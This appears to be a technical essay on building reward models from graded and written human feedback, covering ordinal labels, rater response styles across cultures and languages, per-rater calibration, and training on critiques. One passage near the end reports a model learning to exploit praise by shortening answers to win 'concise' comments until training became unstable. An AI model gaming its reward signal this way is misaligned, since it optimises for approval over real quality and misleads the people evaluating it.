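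The builder can also require the cutpoints to be symmetric, so that "A is slightly better" begins as far above zero as "B is slightly better" begins below it. This leaves three numbers to learn instead of six. Symmetry is a natural assumption because "A is much better than B" and "B is much worse than A" are the same judgment. Asymmetric cutpoints could still help if annotators favour whichever answer appears second. In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred the second answer 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, though stronger models may have written more of the second answers. In the experiments, the symmetric version scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons.

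Learned cutpoints can't replace the break-even question, where users say how much a difference is worth to them, because the cutpoints are measured in units of the random error in people's labels. If annotators can easily tell "better" from "much better", the cutpoints around "better" will be far apart, but people may not care much about a difference they can easily see.

### Results with learned cutpoints

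Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of the two HelpSteer datasets, giving six settings. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark that varies the length and formatting of answers to see whether style misleads the reward model. The table shows each method's average results over the six settings and the number of settings in which it had the best overall score. The "all-threshold" method also learns cutpoints, but it adds a separate penalty for every cutpoint that the reward gap falls on the wrong side of.

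| Method | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Best in how many of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| margins | 62.8% | 75.4% | 1 |
| weights | 62.0% | 76.8% | 2 |
| soft labels | 59.9% | 73.8% | 1 |
| ordinal regression, symmetric | 63.8% | 78.5% | 7 |
| ordinal regression, asymmetric | 60.1% | 75.1% | 0 |
| all-threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% | 1 |

Symmetric ordinal regression is the best single choice, but the simpler repairs did better in four of the twelve comparisons. Weights scored higher on RewardBench for the Mistral model with both datasets. Each figure comes from a single training run with one random seed. In the paper's experiments with corrupted labels, a run that should have scored lower than another scored 3.8 points higher on RewardBench, which suggests that a lead of one or two points could be due to chance.

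A separate comparison tested symmetric ordinal regression against plain Bradley-Terry, using a Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. Ordinal regression reduced the number of misranked RewardBench pairs from 433 to 282. It also reduced the average reward gap on misranked pairs from 3.83 to 0.50, which the researchers take as a sign that the remaining mistakes are close calls. But part of that drop may reflect a smaller reward scale, since the penalty on the cutpoints holds all the rewards closer together. A fairer test would divide each misranked pair's gap by the typical gap in that model. GRPO makes a similar division, so a policy trained with it would benefit little from smaller rewards alone.

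The method also predicts the label itself, which plain Bradley-Terry can't do. On 448 new HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Fitting cutpoints afterwards to models trained with the simpler repairs gave 16.1% and 48.7% at best. About 22% of all HelpSteer2 pairs are labelled "equal" and another 33% are one level away, so always predicting "equal" would score roughly 22% and 55%, which is worse than the method with learned cutpoints but better than the cutpoints fitted afterwards. On validation data from the larger HelpSteer3 dataset, the method scored about 55% and 85%.

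Much of the difficulty seems to come from memorisation. The same model predicted the exact label for 60.2% of the HelpSteer2 pairs it was trained on, twice its rate on new pairs.

### When the labels are wrong

Annotators make mistakes, so Afsharrad and colleagues deliberately corrupted the HelpSteer2 labels in two ways. One method moved a label one level up or down with equal chance, and the other replaced it with one of the seven labels at random. With the original labels, symmetric ordinal regression averaged 84.3% on RewardBench.

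| Share of labels corrupted | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one level did no visible harm. A simple explanation is that such a move never reverses a preference. "Slightly better" becomes "better" or "equal", and "much better" stays positive. The upward and downward moves also cancel out on average. A random label, by contrast, points the wrong way three times in seven when the true label isn't "equal", so replacing half of the labels with random ones reverses about a fifth of those preferences. The researchers give a more complicated explanation, that the noise from one-level moves is systematic and the learned cutpoints absorb it.

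Annotators who always overstate differences, or who always lean towards the first answer, would be different cases, which the experiment did not test.

If a benchmark score doesn't change when every strength label is off by one, the benchmark can't show which spacing of the labels is right. RewardBench and RM-Bench only check which of two answers gets the higher reward, so their scores don't measure the distances between rewards, which matter when training on average rewards.

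### Whether finer labels help at all

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response is better in principle than asking only which one they prefer. It treats each label as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer response A to response B, and assumes that these estimates are right on average. Suppose the true share is 80%. With only two labels, worth 0 and 1, annotators must choose 1 in 80% of cases. With a middle label worth 0.5, they can choose it 40% of the time and 1 the other 60%, which also averages 0.8 but varies less. The model then has less noise to fit, and the paper proves that any finer scale has this advantage over two labels as long as the assumption holds.

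In the experiment, two small reward models learned from the same pairs with coarser or finer labels. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| two | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| three | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| five | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle label, and going from three labels to five added little. On held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, the differences were under one percentage point.

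The dataset only recorded which answer was better, so the researchers drew these graded labels from probabilities that a large reward model calculated for each pair. The labels therefore satisfied the assumption by design, whereas a human annotator's "slightly better" may be wrong on average as well as noisy. The evidence from human labels is weaker but supports the same conclusion. It includes the gain of about a point from weights on HelpSteer2 and the drop from 433 errors to 282 with learned cutpoints.

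A second experiment supports keeping ties. With the total number of pairs fixed, replacing a quarter of them with ties raised the Gemma model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% and left the Llama model's almost unchanged. Training only on ties failed, as one would expect, because a model can satisfy every tie by giving all answers the same reward.

### Small or doubtful

These methods assume different meanings of "slightly better". The phrase can mean that A is certainly better by a small amount, that people would be divided, or that this annotator isn't sure. Margins fit the first meaning and soft labels the second. Weights come closest to the third, since they make a slight preference count as weaker evidence. A lower weight suits a comment that begins "I think" for much the same reason.

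The instructions to annotators often fail to distinguish these meanings. Meta's lowest label combines "negligibly better" and "unsure". NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer2 reserve "slightly better" for differences that are minor "or a matter of personal preference". NVIDIA also tells annotators to prefer the shorter answer when everything else is tied, so some of these labels may reflect little more than length. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This removes the ambiguity, but it requires annotators to predict other people's preferences instead of judging the answers.

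The distinction matters most when several people agree. Suppose ten annotators all say that A is slightly better. If they mean that the difference is small, their agreement confirms this, and the reward gap should stay small. If they mean that 75% of people would prefer A, the gap should be 1.10 whether one annotator says so or all ten do. But if each is 75% sure for independent reasons, the odds that A is better are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. It is then practically certain that A is better, but the labels don't show by how much.

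Meta's data suggest that weaker labels often reflect annotators' doubt. Its helpfulness reward model matched the annotator's choice on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure", which is not much better than chance. Annotators also agreed with each other less when the answers were similar. *Less is More* (2025) reports that reward gaps in three common datasets cluster around zero, interprets this as a sign of ambiguous labels, and finds that models learn pairs with small gaps more slowly. However, those gaps came from models, and a clear but minor improvement should also produce a small gap.

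In the HelpSteer datasets, "slightly better" mostly means a small difference, because of how NVIDIA cleaned the labels. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three closest labels, discarded the pair if those three were more than two levels apart, and rounded the average. The only opposite labels this rule allows together are "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better", and any mixture of those two rounds to "equal". The annotators whose labels were kept therefore agreed on the direction of every "slightly better" in the final data, though any dropped as outliers may have disagreed. A soft label of 0.75 describes such a pair poorly, which may be one reason soft labels had the lowest averages in the table of results.

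Throwing away slight preferences is also risky. For Llama 3, Meta filtered out pairs with similar responses before training its reward model. This removed useful comparisons if the labels recorded small but real improvements rather than mostly guesses. Similar pairs become more common as a system improves. Over Meta's 14 batches of Llama 2 data, the share marked "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply while "significantly better" became rarer.

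Groups of annotators also differ in how often they choose "slightly". In HelpSteer3, annotators from one company mostly chose "better", while those from another company, who worked on the languages other than English, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its staff to give stronger judgments, though the prompts differed too. If training is the reason, a single set of cutpoints won't suit both groups.

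A builder who controls the form can avoid most of this by asking annotators separately how much better the output is and how sure they are. The first answer sets the target gap and the second sets the weight. For existing labels, it helps to have ten people rejudge a sample of the "slightly better" pairs. If nearly all of them choose the same output, the builder can give the pair a small target gap at full weight, for example with the loss (*d* − 0.5)². If they split six to four, a soft label of 0.6 describes the pair better, and the resulting target gap of 0.41 reflects their disagreement.

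## Adjusting for differences between people, languages and cultures

Two users receive the same three-page summary of a report. One calls it "good" and the other "amazing". The second user may like it more, perhaps because she wanted detail and the first wanted something short. Or they may like it equally, but the first saves strong words and high numbers for rare occasions. Or the words may mean different things to them, because they grew up in different countries or write in different languages.

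A builder should correct only for differences in habits and word meanings. If the first user gives a lower score because she values brevity, the reward should reflect that score, since raising it would remove her preference from the reward. Wadhwa and colleagues make much the same distinction between people who judge an output differently and people who attach different labels to the same judgment.

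To find out which explanation applies, the builder can have both users judge the same ten outputs. If they rank the outputs alike but describe them differently, the cause is more likely habit or meaning. If the rankings differ, the users probably value different things, although careless answers can also make rankings differ. Asking for a number as well helps to separate habit from meaning. Someone who avoids strong words will probably avoid the ends of a slider too, whereas a difference that comes only from what "quite good" means to each user should disappear when they give numbers. But a user who is harder to please in every respect looks the same as a reserved one, because she ranks the outputs as others do and scores them all lower.

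### Response styles across countries

Survey researchers call a habit of this kind a response style. The four most studied are tending to agree whatever the question, tending to disagree, favouring the ends of the scale and favouring the middle. Harzing's survey of 26 countries, summarised in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017), found large differences in all four. Respondents in Japan agreed least and chose the middle most often. Differences also appeared within countries. In Malaysia, respondents of Chinese descent generally fell between Malay respondents and those in China and Hong Kong.

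People's response styles vary more within cultural groups than between them. *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (Peter Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, 2016) analysed answers from 7,122 adults in 55 cultural groups across 33 nations. It measured agreement as a person's average answer over 19 unrelated items, some worded in opposite directions, and extremity as the number of times the person chose either end of the six-point scale. About 25% of the variation in agreement and 26% in extremity lay between groups. Guessing a person's style from their group's average therefore gives a typical error about 87% (√0.75) as large as guessing without knowing the group. Even this small gain may be overstated, because the researchers recruited people through social networks and community groups, so some of the differences between groups may reflect who took part.

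A person's response style also depends on the question format. The same people read short portraits of others and rated how similar each was to themselves. Those who agreed a lot on the ordinary scale showed little tendency to call the portraits similar, but those who gave extreme answers on one tended to do so on the other. Older people agreed more on the ordinary scale, while younger people agreed more on the portraits. *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons* (Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras, 2006) likewise found that national differences in style changed with the question format. *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys* (2009) found tentative evidence that styles are also stronger on personally relevant topics. A builder therefore can't take a country's average from a survey about values and apply it to comments on computer code.

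Researchers disagree about the causes. Harzing found that people agreed with survey statements more often in countries with more collectivism, more acceptance of unequal power and more discomfort with uncertainty. A 2005 study of ten nations, which Smith and colleagues review, confirmed the link with collectivism but found the opposite relationship for the other two. The evidence on extreme answers also conflicts. Smith and a co-author found them more common among managers in individualistic countries, while *Cultural Bias in Parent Reports* cites a study in which mothers from more collectivist settings gave more of them.

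Some differences that look cultural may come from circumstances. He and van de Vijver (2016), in *Response styles in factual items*, found that an extreme answering style was more common among people with less education and weaker literacy, and when there was background noise or another person in the room. It was less common among men, whereas in the 55 groups men gave slightly more extreme answers than women, by about half an item out of 19. A builder can correct for a style without knowing its cause, but the cause affects how long the correction stays valid, since a style that comes from a noisy room may be gone the next day.

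### The same label in another language

Companies that collect ratings in several languages usually translate one set of labels and give each translation the same value. Tom Smith's *Methods for Assessing and Calibrating Response Scales Across Countries and Languages* (2004) reports a test of whether such labels are equally strong across languages. Interviewers asked 117 Americans, 221 Germans and 405 Japanese people to place phrases on a scale from 0 (strongest disagreement) to 20 (strongest agreement).

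The American and German ratings had a correlation of 0.99, but some words differed. "Agree" averaged 16.1 and its German counterpart "stimme zu" about 17.4. On a similar scale for importance, "unimportant" averaged 3.6 and "unwichtig" 2.2. If a builder gives both versions of "agree" the same value on a reward scale from 0 to 1, the error is about 0.07. That is smaller than many differences between individuals, but it affects every German user in the same direction, so collecting more comments won't average it out.

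These gaps could come from response style instead of meaning, since the participants rated the words on a numeric scale. Mohler, Smith and Harkness (1998) report in *Respondents' ratings of expressions from response scales* that Germans and Americans used different ranges of the numbers. But at least part of the difference must lie in the words, because a German preference for the ends of the scale would make every German word look more extreme, and "bestimmt" scored weaker than "definitely". The Japanese results are harder to interpret because the strong Japanese terms for agreement and disagreement always scored closer to the middle than the English ones, which would happen if the words were weaker or if the respondents preferred numbers near the middle.

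Translation involves a lot of choice. For the Japanese study, two bilingual translators worked separately on about 50 English terms, and only one of their translations matched exactly. When Garí Soler and Apidianaki had English adjective scales translated, some words had no good equivalent, and others that differed in strength became equally strong. In one dataset, 45% of the English scales contained words of equal strength, compared with 58% of the French ones. Translating a word list from English will therefore remove some distinctions and add others. The multilingual version of BERT they tested also ranked adjectives less well than models trained on a single language, except in French.

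A builder can test a current LLM judge or sentiment model by asking speakers of each language or dialect to write comments on the same outputs and to rate those outputs privately, then comparing the scorer's average error for each group. If the scorer rates one group's comments 10 points too low and another's correctly, the difference needs fixing whether the cause is translation, dialect or unfamiliar slang. Translating the same comments into several languages and checking whether the scores match is a weaker test, because a good scorer should rate "stimme zu" higher than "agree" if the German phrase is stronger.

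### "Quite good" in Britain and America

Differences can arise within one language too. In 2018 the polling company YouGov asked people in Britain to score evaluative words from 0, "very negative", to 10, "very positive". IFLScience's *Have you ever wondered how great "good" really is?* puts the sample at about 1,000. YouGov ran the same survey in the United States.

| Word | Britain | United States |
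|---|---|---|
| abysmal | 1.21 | 2.55 |
| terrible | 1.75 | 2.23 |
| mediocre | 4.29 | 4.28 |
| average | 5.09 | 5.43 |
| outstanding | 9.11 | 8.59 |
| perfect | 9.16 | 8.75 |

The American averages cover a narrower range. Perhaps more Americans avoided the ends of the scale, or more of them clicked at random, which also pulls averages towards the middle. Neither explains why Britons thought "abysmal" was worse than "terrible" while Americans thought it was milder, because a general habit of using numbers can't reverse the order of two words.

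In the British survey, "not bad" scored 5.13, just above "average", below "OK" at 5.51 and well below "good" at 6.92. VADER, by contrast, scores "not bad" almost the same as "good". People disagreed about the phrase, and only 33% gave it exactly 5, compared with 66% for "average".

Guides to English often warn that "quite good" is faint praise in Britain and real praise in America. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025), the best recent test, only partly supports this. In the study, 23 people in Britain and 26 in the United States read short scenes and moved a slider to show, for example, how helpful a speaker had found some advice. Each person saw seven adjectives, such as "helpful" and "boring", alone and with five different modifiers.

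British participants interpreted "quite" as weaker than Americans did, by 0.28 standard deviations (p = 0.023), and "very" as stronger by the same amount (p = 0.032). An overall test supported some difference between the countries (p = 0.006), but because the study compared five modifiers, neither individual result would be significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. In a second experiment with 39 people, where a narrator described the scene instead of a character speaking, the difference for "quite" remained but the difference for "very" disappeared.

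In the first experiment, the difference in "quite" appeared only with negative adjectives such as "boring" and "difficult". The study found no difference with "helpful", "impressive" and "understandable", which are more like "good", although with only 49 people it could easily have missed a modest one. The polls add little. According to Quartz's *How good is not bad depends if you're American or British*, Britons and Americans scored "quite bad" about the same. Since Britons scored most negative words lower than Americans did, this fits a weaker British "quite", but again only for criticism. A builder has no good basis yet for automatically discounting a British "quite good". Asking a few hundred users in each country to place the phrase between "okay" and "very good" would show whether a particular product needs the discount.

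### Standardising each rater's scores

The simplest way to avoid response styles is to ask people to rank outputs. Harzing describes a second study, *Rating versus ranking* (2009), with 1,965 undergraduates and 1,714 business students. Moving from five scale points to seven reduced extreme and middle answers but did little to reduce differences in how readily people agreed or disagreed. Ranking eliminated all of these differences. However, a ranking doesn't show how good the outputs are, and most users see only one output, so they have nothing to rank.

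When the scores already exist, the usual remedy is to standardise them, which means applying GRPO's calculation to all of one person's scores instead of to a group of answers. Suppose seven outputs, A to G, improve in equal steps. A reserved rater and an effusive one agree about their quality and would score them like this:

| Output | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
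| Reserved rater | 42 | 46 | 50 | 54 | 58 | 62 | 66 |
| Effusive rater | 56 | 62 | 68 | 74 | 80 | 86 | 92 |

If both raters see A to D, standardising removes the difference in style completely, because each rater's scores become −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

Now suppose the effusive rater sees A to D while the reserved rater sees the better set, D to G. Standardising produces the same four numbers for each of them. Output D gets +1.34 from one rater and −1.34 from the other, though they agree about it. These are the averages for each set:

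| Method | A to D, effusive rater | D to G, reserved rater |
|---|---|---|
| raw scores | 65 | 60 |
| standardised scores | 0 | 0 |
| reserved scores converted to the effusive rater's scale | 65 | 83 |

The raw scores rank the worse set higher, and the standardised scores show no difference between the two. If D to G came from a newer version of the policy, standardising would hide all the improvement. The conversion in the last row gives the right answer, but it requires knowing how both people would score the same outputs.

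Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) object in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* that standardising mixes differences in how people use a scale with real differences in what they are reporting. Machino and colleagues could standardise safely because every participant judged the same scenes. A builder with paid raters can achieve much the same by assigning outputs at random, provided each person rates enough of them. The average quality of four random outputs typically differs from the overall average by half a standard deviation, and the average of 100 by a tenth. Product users choose their own tasks, so a lawyer and a student may see very different work even if both leave many comments.

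### Cutpoints for each rater

A more flexible approach gives each rater their own cutpoints in the ordinal model from the previous section. Suppose an output has a quality of 1, and three people choose between "okay", "good" and "amazing". Each person's cutpoints are the quality levels at which "good" and "amazing" begin.

| Rater | Cutpoints | "Okay" | "Good" | "Amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| typical | 0 and 2 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
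| generous | −1 and 1 | 12% | 38% | 50% |
| prefers the middle | −1 and 3 | 12% | 76% | 12% |

The generous rater's cutpoints are both one step lower, and the cutpoints of the rater who prefers the middle are further apart. "Amazing" is therefore weaker evidence of quality when it comes from the generous rater. Two numbers per person, a shift and a stretch, are enough to describe these patterns. The model estimates them together with the rewards, but it can distinguish a generous rater from one who saw good work only if other people judged the same or similar outputs.

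Most users leave too few comments for a reliable estimate of their own. Partial pooling deals with this by moving each person's estimate towards the average for everyone. For the shift, a simple version is

estimated shift = *n* / (*n* + λ) × average difference,

where *n* is the number of comments and the average difference is how far the person's scores lie above what others would give such outputs. λ is the variance of a single score's random error divided by the variance of true shifts between people. Suppose individual scores have an error of about 20 points and true shifts vary by about 10, so that λ = 400/100 = 4. If a user scores outputs 10 points above other people on average, the estimated shift is 2 points after one comment, 5 after four and 9 after 36. One enthusiastic comment barely affects how the system reads the next one.

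*Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser, 2024) shows that allowing cutpoints to vary can change a conclusion. An earlier study of 45 countries found that people reported more intense love in more developed countries, up to a point after which the pattern might reverse. Ulitzsch and colleagues let each country's cutpoints spread or narrow to reflect a preference for extreme or middling answers. The standardised coefficient for the curve fell from −0.29 to −0.14, and its uncertainty interval now included zero. The intervals before and after the adjustment overlapped almost completely, so the original finding could still be true, but it depended on assuming that everyone used the scale in the same way.

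The choice of correction also matters. In *Correcting for Extreme Response Style*, Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2023) compared two common models and found that they are based on different ideas of extreme responding, so they predict different answers. Ulitzsch and colleagues recommend trying several plausible corrections. The builder of a reward model could fit two of them and examine any outputs whose ranking changes.

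### Anchoring vignettes and calibration questions

Anchoring vignettes, which Gary King and colleagues proposed in 2004, are short descriptions of imaginary people that every respondent rates. In a health survey, for example, respondents rate the health of these imaginary people as well as their own. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the ratings of the imaginary people reveal how each person uses the scale.

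A builder can use sample answers as the vignettes. Suppose a reserved user calls a weak sample "poor", a middling one "okay" and a strong one "good", while an effusive user calls them "good", "great" and "amazing". If each later calls a new answer "good", the reserved user has rated it level with the strong sample and the effusive user with the weak one. This comparison doesn't require assigning numbers to the words or assuming how far apart they are.

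The method works only if people use words for the samples as they do for their own work, and if everyone perceives each sample in the same way. Benjamin and colleagues relay the economist Angus Deaton's objection that readers may be unable to imagine the situation of someone unlike themselves, so different readers rate different situations. Sample answers avoid much of that problem because the builder can show them in full. The first assumption is more doubtful, since a user with a deadline may judge an answer written for her more harshly than a sample written for someone else.

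Differences in values can also make the samples unreliable. If the strong sample is long and a user dislikes length, she will give it a low rating and look reserved. The correction would then raise all her scores, including those for answers that were too long for her. Samples are safer if they differ in ways few people dispute, such as the number of factual errors.

Benjamin and colleagues extend this reasoning with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. They gave 3,358 American online workers 18 such questions, each answered on a slider from 0 to 100. Nine briefly described a situation, and nine were visual, such as how dark a circle was. From the answers, they estimated a shift and a stretch for each person. Their model assumes that one person's answers are a straight-line transformation of another's, apart from random error, as in the example of the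 two raters.

People who gave higher ratings to the circles and shapes also tended to report higher well-being, with a correlation of 0.12. The correlation was 0.39 for the written situations, but part of that may be because people filled in missing details from their own lives. Roughly three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all the questions. Having a user rate a few grey circles could therefore help adjust for some of their rating habits, but not those specific to judging writing or code.

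A single shift for everyone in a group would not have worked, because many demographic groups gave similar ratings where the average answer was near 70 but diverged where it was near 55. Scale use also changed over time. When the researchers asked again after about seven weeks, nearly 90% of the variation in people's stretch persisted, but only about half of the variation in their shift did. A system that calibrates users once and keeps the result for years will eventually apply many outdated corrections.

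A handful of calibration questions gives a biased and noisy correction for any one person, which is the most serious limitation for rewards. Benjamin and colleagues therefore estimate averages and relationships across many people instead of correcting individual scores. Adjusting for scale use and random error cut the apparent variation in well-being by more than half but barely changed the links between life satisfaction and demographic characteristics. In a commentary, Kaiser (2026) notes that no one has shown that the results hold across cultures. He adds that even if everyone used the scale in the same way, the neutral point would still be unknown, which is a problem for rewards that need a meaningful zero.

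### Whose judgments the reward follows

Response styles can determine which group a reward model favours. Suppose 60 reserved users score short answers 55 and long ones 45, while 40 effusive users score short answers 50 and long ones 90. On raw scores, long answers average 63 and short ones 53, so training favours the minority's preference. Standardising each person's scores gives every user equal weight, so short answers score higher on average.

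The effusive users may care four times as much about length, or they may put 40 points between any two things they can tell apart. Having both groups rate the same sample answers helps distinguish these cases. If the effusive users also put 40 points between samples that reserved users place 10 apart, the large gap probably comes from how they express themselves. If both groups place the samples 10 apart, the effusive users probably do care more about length.

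When groups differ in size, overall accuracy can also hide a reward model's failure on a smaller one. If a model predicts 75% of choices correctly for nine tenths of its users and 50% for the rest, its overall accuracy is 72.5%, although it does no better than guessing for the smaller group. Reporting accuracy separately for each language and group of raters would expose the failure. Correcting for response styles might not fix it, because the smaller group may have different preferences.

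### Privacy and guesses from nationality

To estimate how someone uses words, a system has to link that person's comments over time, which creates a privacy risk. In the study by Benjamin and colleagues, people's ratings of the calibration questions varied with age, income, education, employment, marital status and religiousness. A stored shift and stretch could therefore hint at these characteristics, though probably weakly. A builder can reduce the risk by keeping only those two numbers, storing them on the user's device and deleting them after a few months. Deletion makes sense anyway because the numbers are only partly stable over time. A builder could instead calibrate with two sample answers in the feedback form and discard the calibration at the end of the session.

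A user's country is a poor substitute for an individual profile, because national averages describe individuals badly, even for phrases with a national reputation. In a later YouGov poll, 68% of Britons said that "with the greatest respect" means the speaker thinks you are an idiot, and so did 40% of Americans. Britons split almost evenly on "I hear what you say", with 48% taking it as disagreement and 45% as acceptance. The answer options came from a joke about British English, so the poll may exaggerate the hidden meanings. Even so, a scorer that applied the "British" reading to every British user would often be wrong.

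Guessing is also unfair, because two users who write the same words about the same answer would affect the system differently depending on where they seem to come from. Correcting for the language of a comment is safer, since the scorer can observe the language directly and the builder can measure what its words mean to its speakers. For an anonymous user with no history, the builder can use the average reading of the words in that language and give the comment less weight because the user's style is unknown.

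## Training on the comment without reducing it to one number

Even after a builder has corrected for language and habit, each comment becomes a single number. Luo and colleagues object to this on three grounds. Different faults can earn the same score. For example, a comment that one answer is correct but redundant and a comment that another is compact but full of typos can both become 0.8. Many comments, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", have no obvious score. And scores aren't comparable across tasks, because praise is easier to earn for simple arithmetic than for a hard programming problem.

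A builder can partly address the last two objections. Giving doubtful comments less weight deals with much of the uncertainty, and group-normalised rewards compare an answer only with other answers to the same request. The first objection is harder to meet, because a reward of 0.8 can't show whether the answer needs cutting or proofreading, whatever values the words are given.

### Asking for the answer that would draw praise

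Luo and colleagues propose a feedback-conditional policy, a model that takes a comment as input along with the request. It works like this:

1. The original model answers many requests, and a person or another model comments on each answer.
2. The builder puts the comment in front of the request and trains the model to reproduce the answer that drew it. Bad answers stay in the data, since the comment marks them as bad.
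3. In use, the builder puts praise in front of the request, and the model writes the kind of answer that tends to draw such praise.
4. To improve further, the model answers new requests with praise in front, receives a fresh comment on each answer, and trains on the answer paired with the comment it really got.

With perfect training, the policy after step 2 is

π(*o* | *x*, *c*) ∝ π₀(*o* | *x*) × *P*(*c* | *x*, *o*),

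where *x* is the request, *o* the answer, *c* the comment, π₀ the original model and *P*(*c* | *x*, *o*) the chance that this answer draws this comment. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the builder asks for answers that would draw the comment "correct and concise".

| Type of answer | Share before | Chance of drawing the comment | Share when asked for it | Log of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
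| correct and short | 10% | 60% | 67.4% | −0.51 |
| correct but long | 50% | 5% | 28.1% | −3.00 |
| wrong | 40% | 1% | 4.5% | −4.61 |

Nobody assigned a value to "concise", yet the method still maximises a number. Suppose a builder used ordinary reinforcement learning with log *P*(praise | *x*, *o*) as the reward, and subtracted the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, which is the average of log(π/π₀). The goal is then to maximise

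average of [log *P*(praise | *x*, *o*) − log(π(*o*)/π₀(*o*))].

Write π* for the policy in the formula above when the comment is praise, and *Z* for the original model's overall chance of drawing praise, 0.089 in the example. Since π* = π₀ × *P* / *Z*, the expression equals

log *Z* − average of log(π(*o*)/π*(*o*)).

The average on the right is never negative, and is zero only when π and π* are the same. So the best policy is π*, the one that comes from conditioning on praise. Luo and colleagues derive this equivalence themselves.

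The last column of the table is therefore a set of rewards, and the gaps between them depend on how often people write a certain phrase. Replacing a wrong answer with a long correct one raises the reward by 1.61, while shortening a correct answer raises it by 2.48. A builder might not have chosen those gaps. They also depend on users' response style. If generous users described 30% of the long answers as "correct and concise", the model would produce long answers 70% of the time when asked for an answer that earns that praise.

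### How it compares with rewards

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano wrote all the comments. In a single reply, GPT-5-nano imitated a casual user, then a professional reviewer, and then gave a score from 0 to 10. The GRPO baseline used those scores, while the new method used the reviewer's words. The other baseline, rejection fine-tuning, trains only on correct answers.

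| Method | Mathematics, five tests | General reasoning, three tests |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| rejection fine-tuning | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| feedback-conditional policy, steps 1 to 3 | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| rejection fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| feedback-conditional policy, all four steps | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The full method matches GRPO. A lead of 0.3 points means little when GRPO was 5.8 points ahead on one mathematics test and 3.5 behind on another. Matching GRPO is still a respectable result, because numeric rewards suit mathematics unusually well.

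The model learned what the comments meant. It solved 68.5% of the problems in one test when praise preceded the request and 17.1% when harsh criticism did. A comment mentioning superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 23% to 74%.

The experiment still used numbers in several places. Before commenting, GPT-5-nano saw the correct answer, which real users would not have had. The researchers kept only problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and trained on one answer of each kind. They also used the 0 to 10 scores to decide which comments counted as praise. In a separate comparison, comments in the casual user's style lowered accuracy from 35.3% to 32.8%.

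A model can also learn to exploit praise. When the praise included words like "concise", the answers got shorter, which drew more praise for being concise and made them shorter still, until training became unstable. The researchers fixed this by removing comments about length. Training on a numeric reward for brevity could cause the same feedback loop.

### Learning from the revision and from the critique

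A model can often fix an answer after reading a critique, but users want a good answer the first time. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two methods for training a model on critiques so that it no longer needs them after training.

In self-distillation, the model answers a request, reads a critique and writes a revised answer. Training then makes the revised answer more probable as a reply to the original request without the critique. The strength of that update still depends on a numeric reward. Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and that 2 of 8 first attempts and all 8 revisions are right. Subtracting the average reward of the revisions, as GRPO would, gives each revision 1 − 1 = 0, so the model learns nothing. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts, which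 gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and approaches zero only when the first attempts are good too.

In feedback modelling, the model learns to predict the critique of its own answer, alongside ordinary training on rewards. This helps most when success is rare. The original model solved about one in a thousand of the Binary Matrix puzzles below, so a reward for success provides almost no training signal at first, whereas every failed attempt comes with a critique to predict. The prediction has to remain a side task. When Luo and colleagues trained a model only to write critiques, using their brief comments, its average mathematics score fell from 27.0% to 9.1%.

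Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on critiques from Qwen3-235B, a model with about 29 times as many parameters. The table shows results on first attempts, without critiques.

| Task | Original | GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
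| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories), out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench, out of 10 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

GRPO reached 95.0% on Binary Matrix when it also trained on the revisions, so part of that gap comes from having a second attempt. The same change did not improve results on the other two puzzles. Replacing each critique with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect made self-distillation clearly worse, which is good evidence that the critiques contained useful information that a score would have lost.

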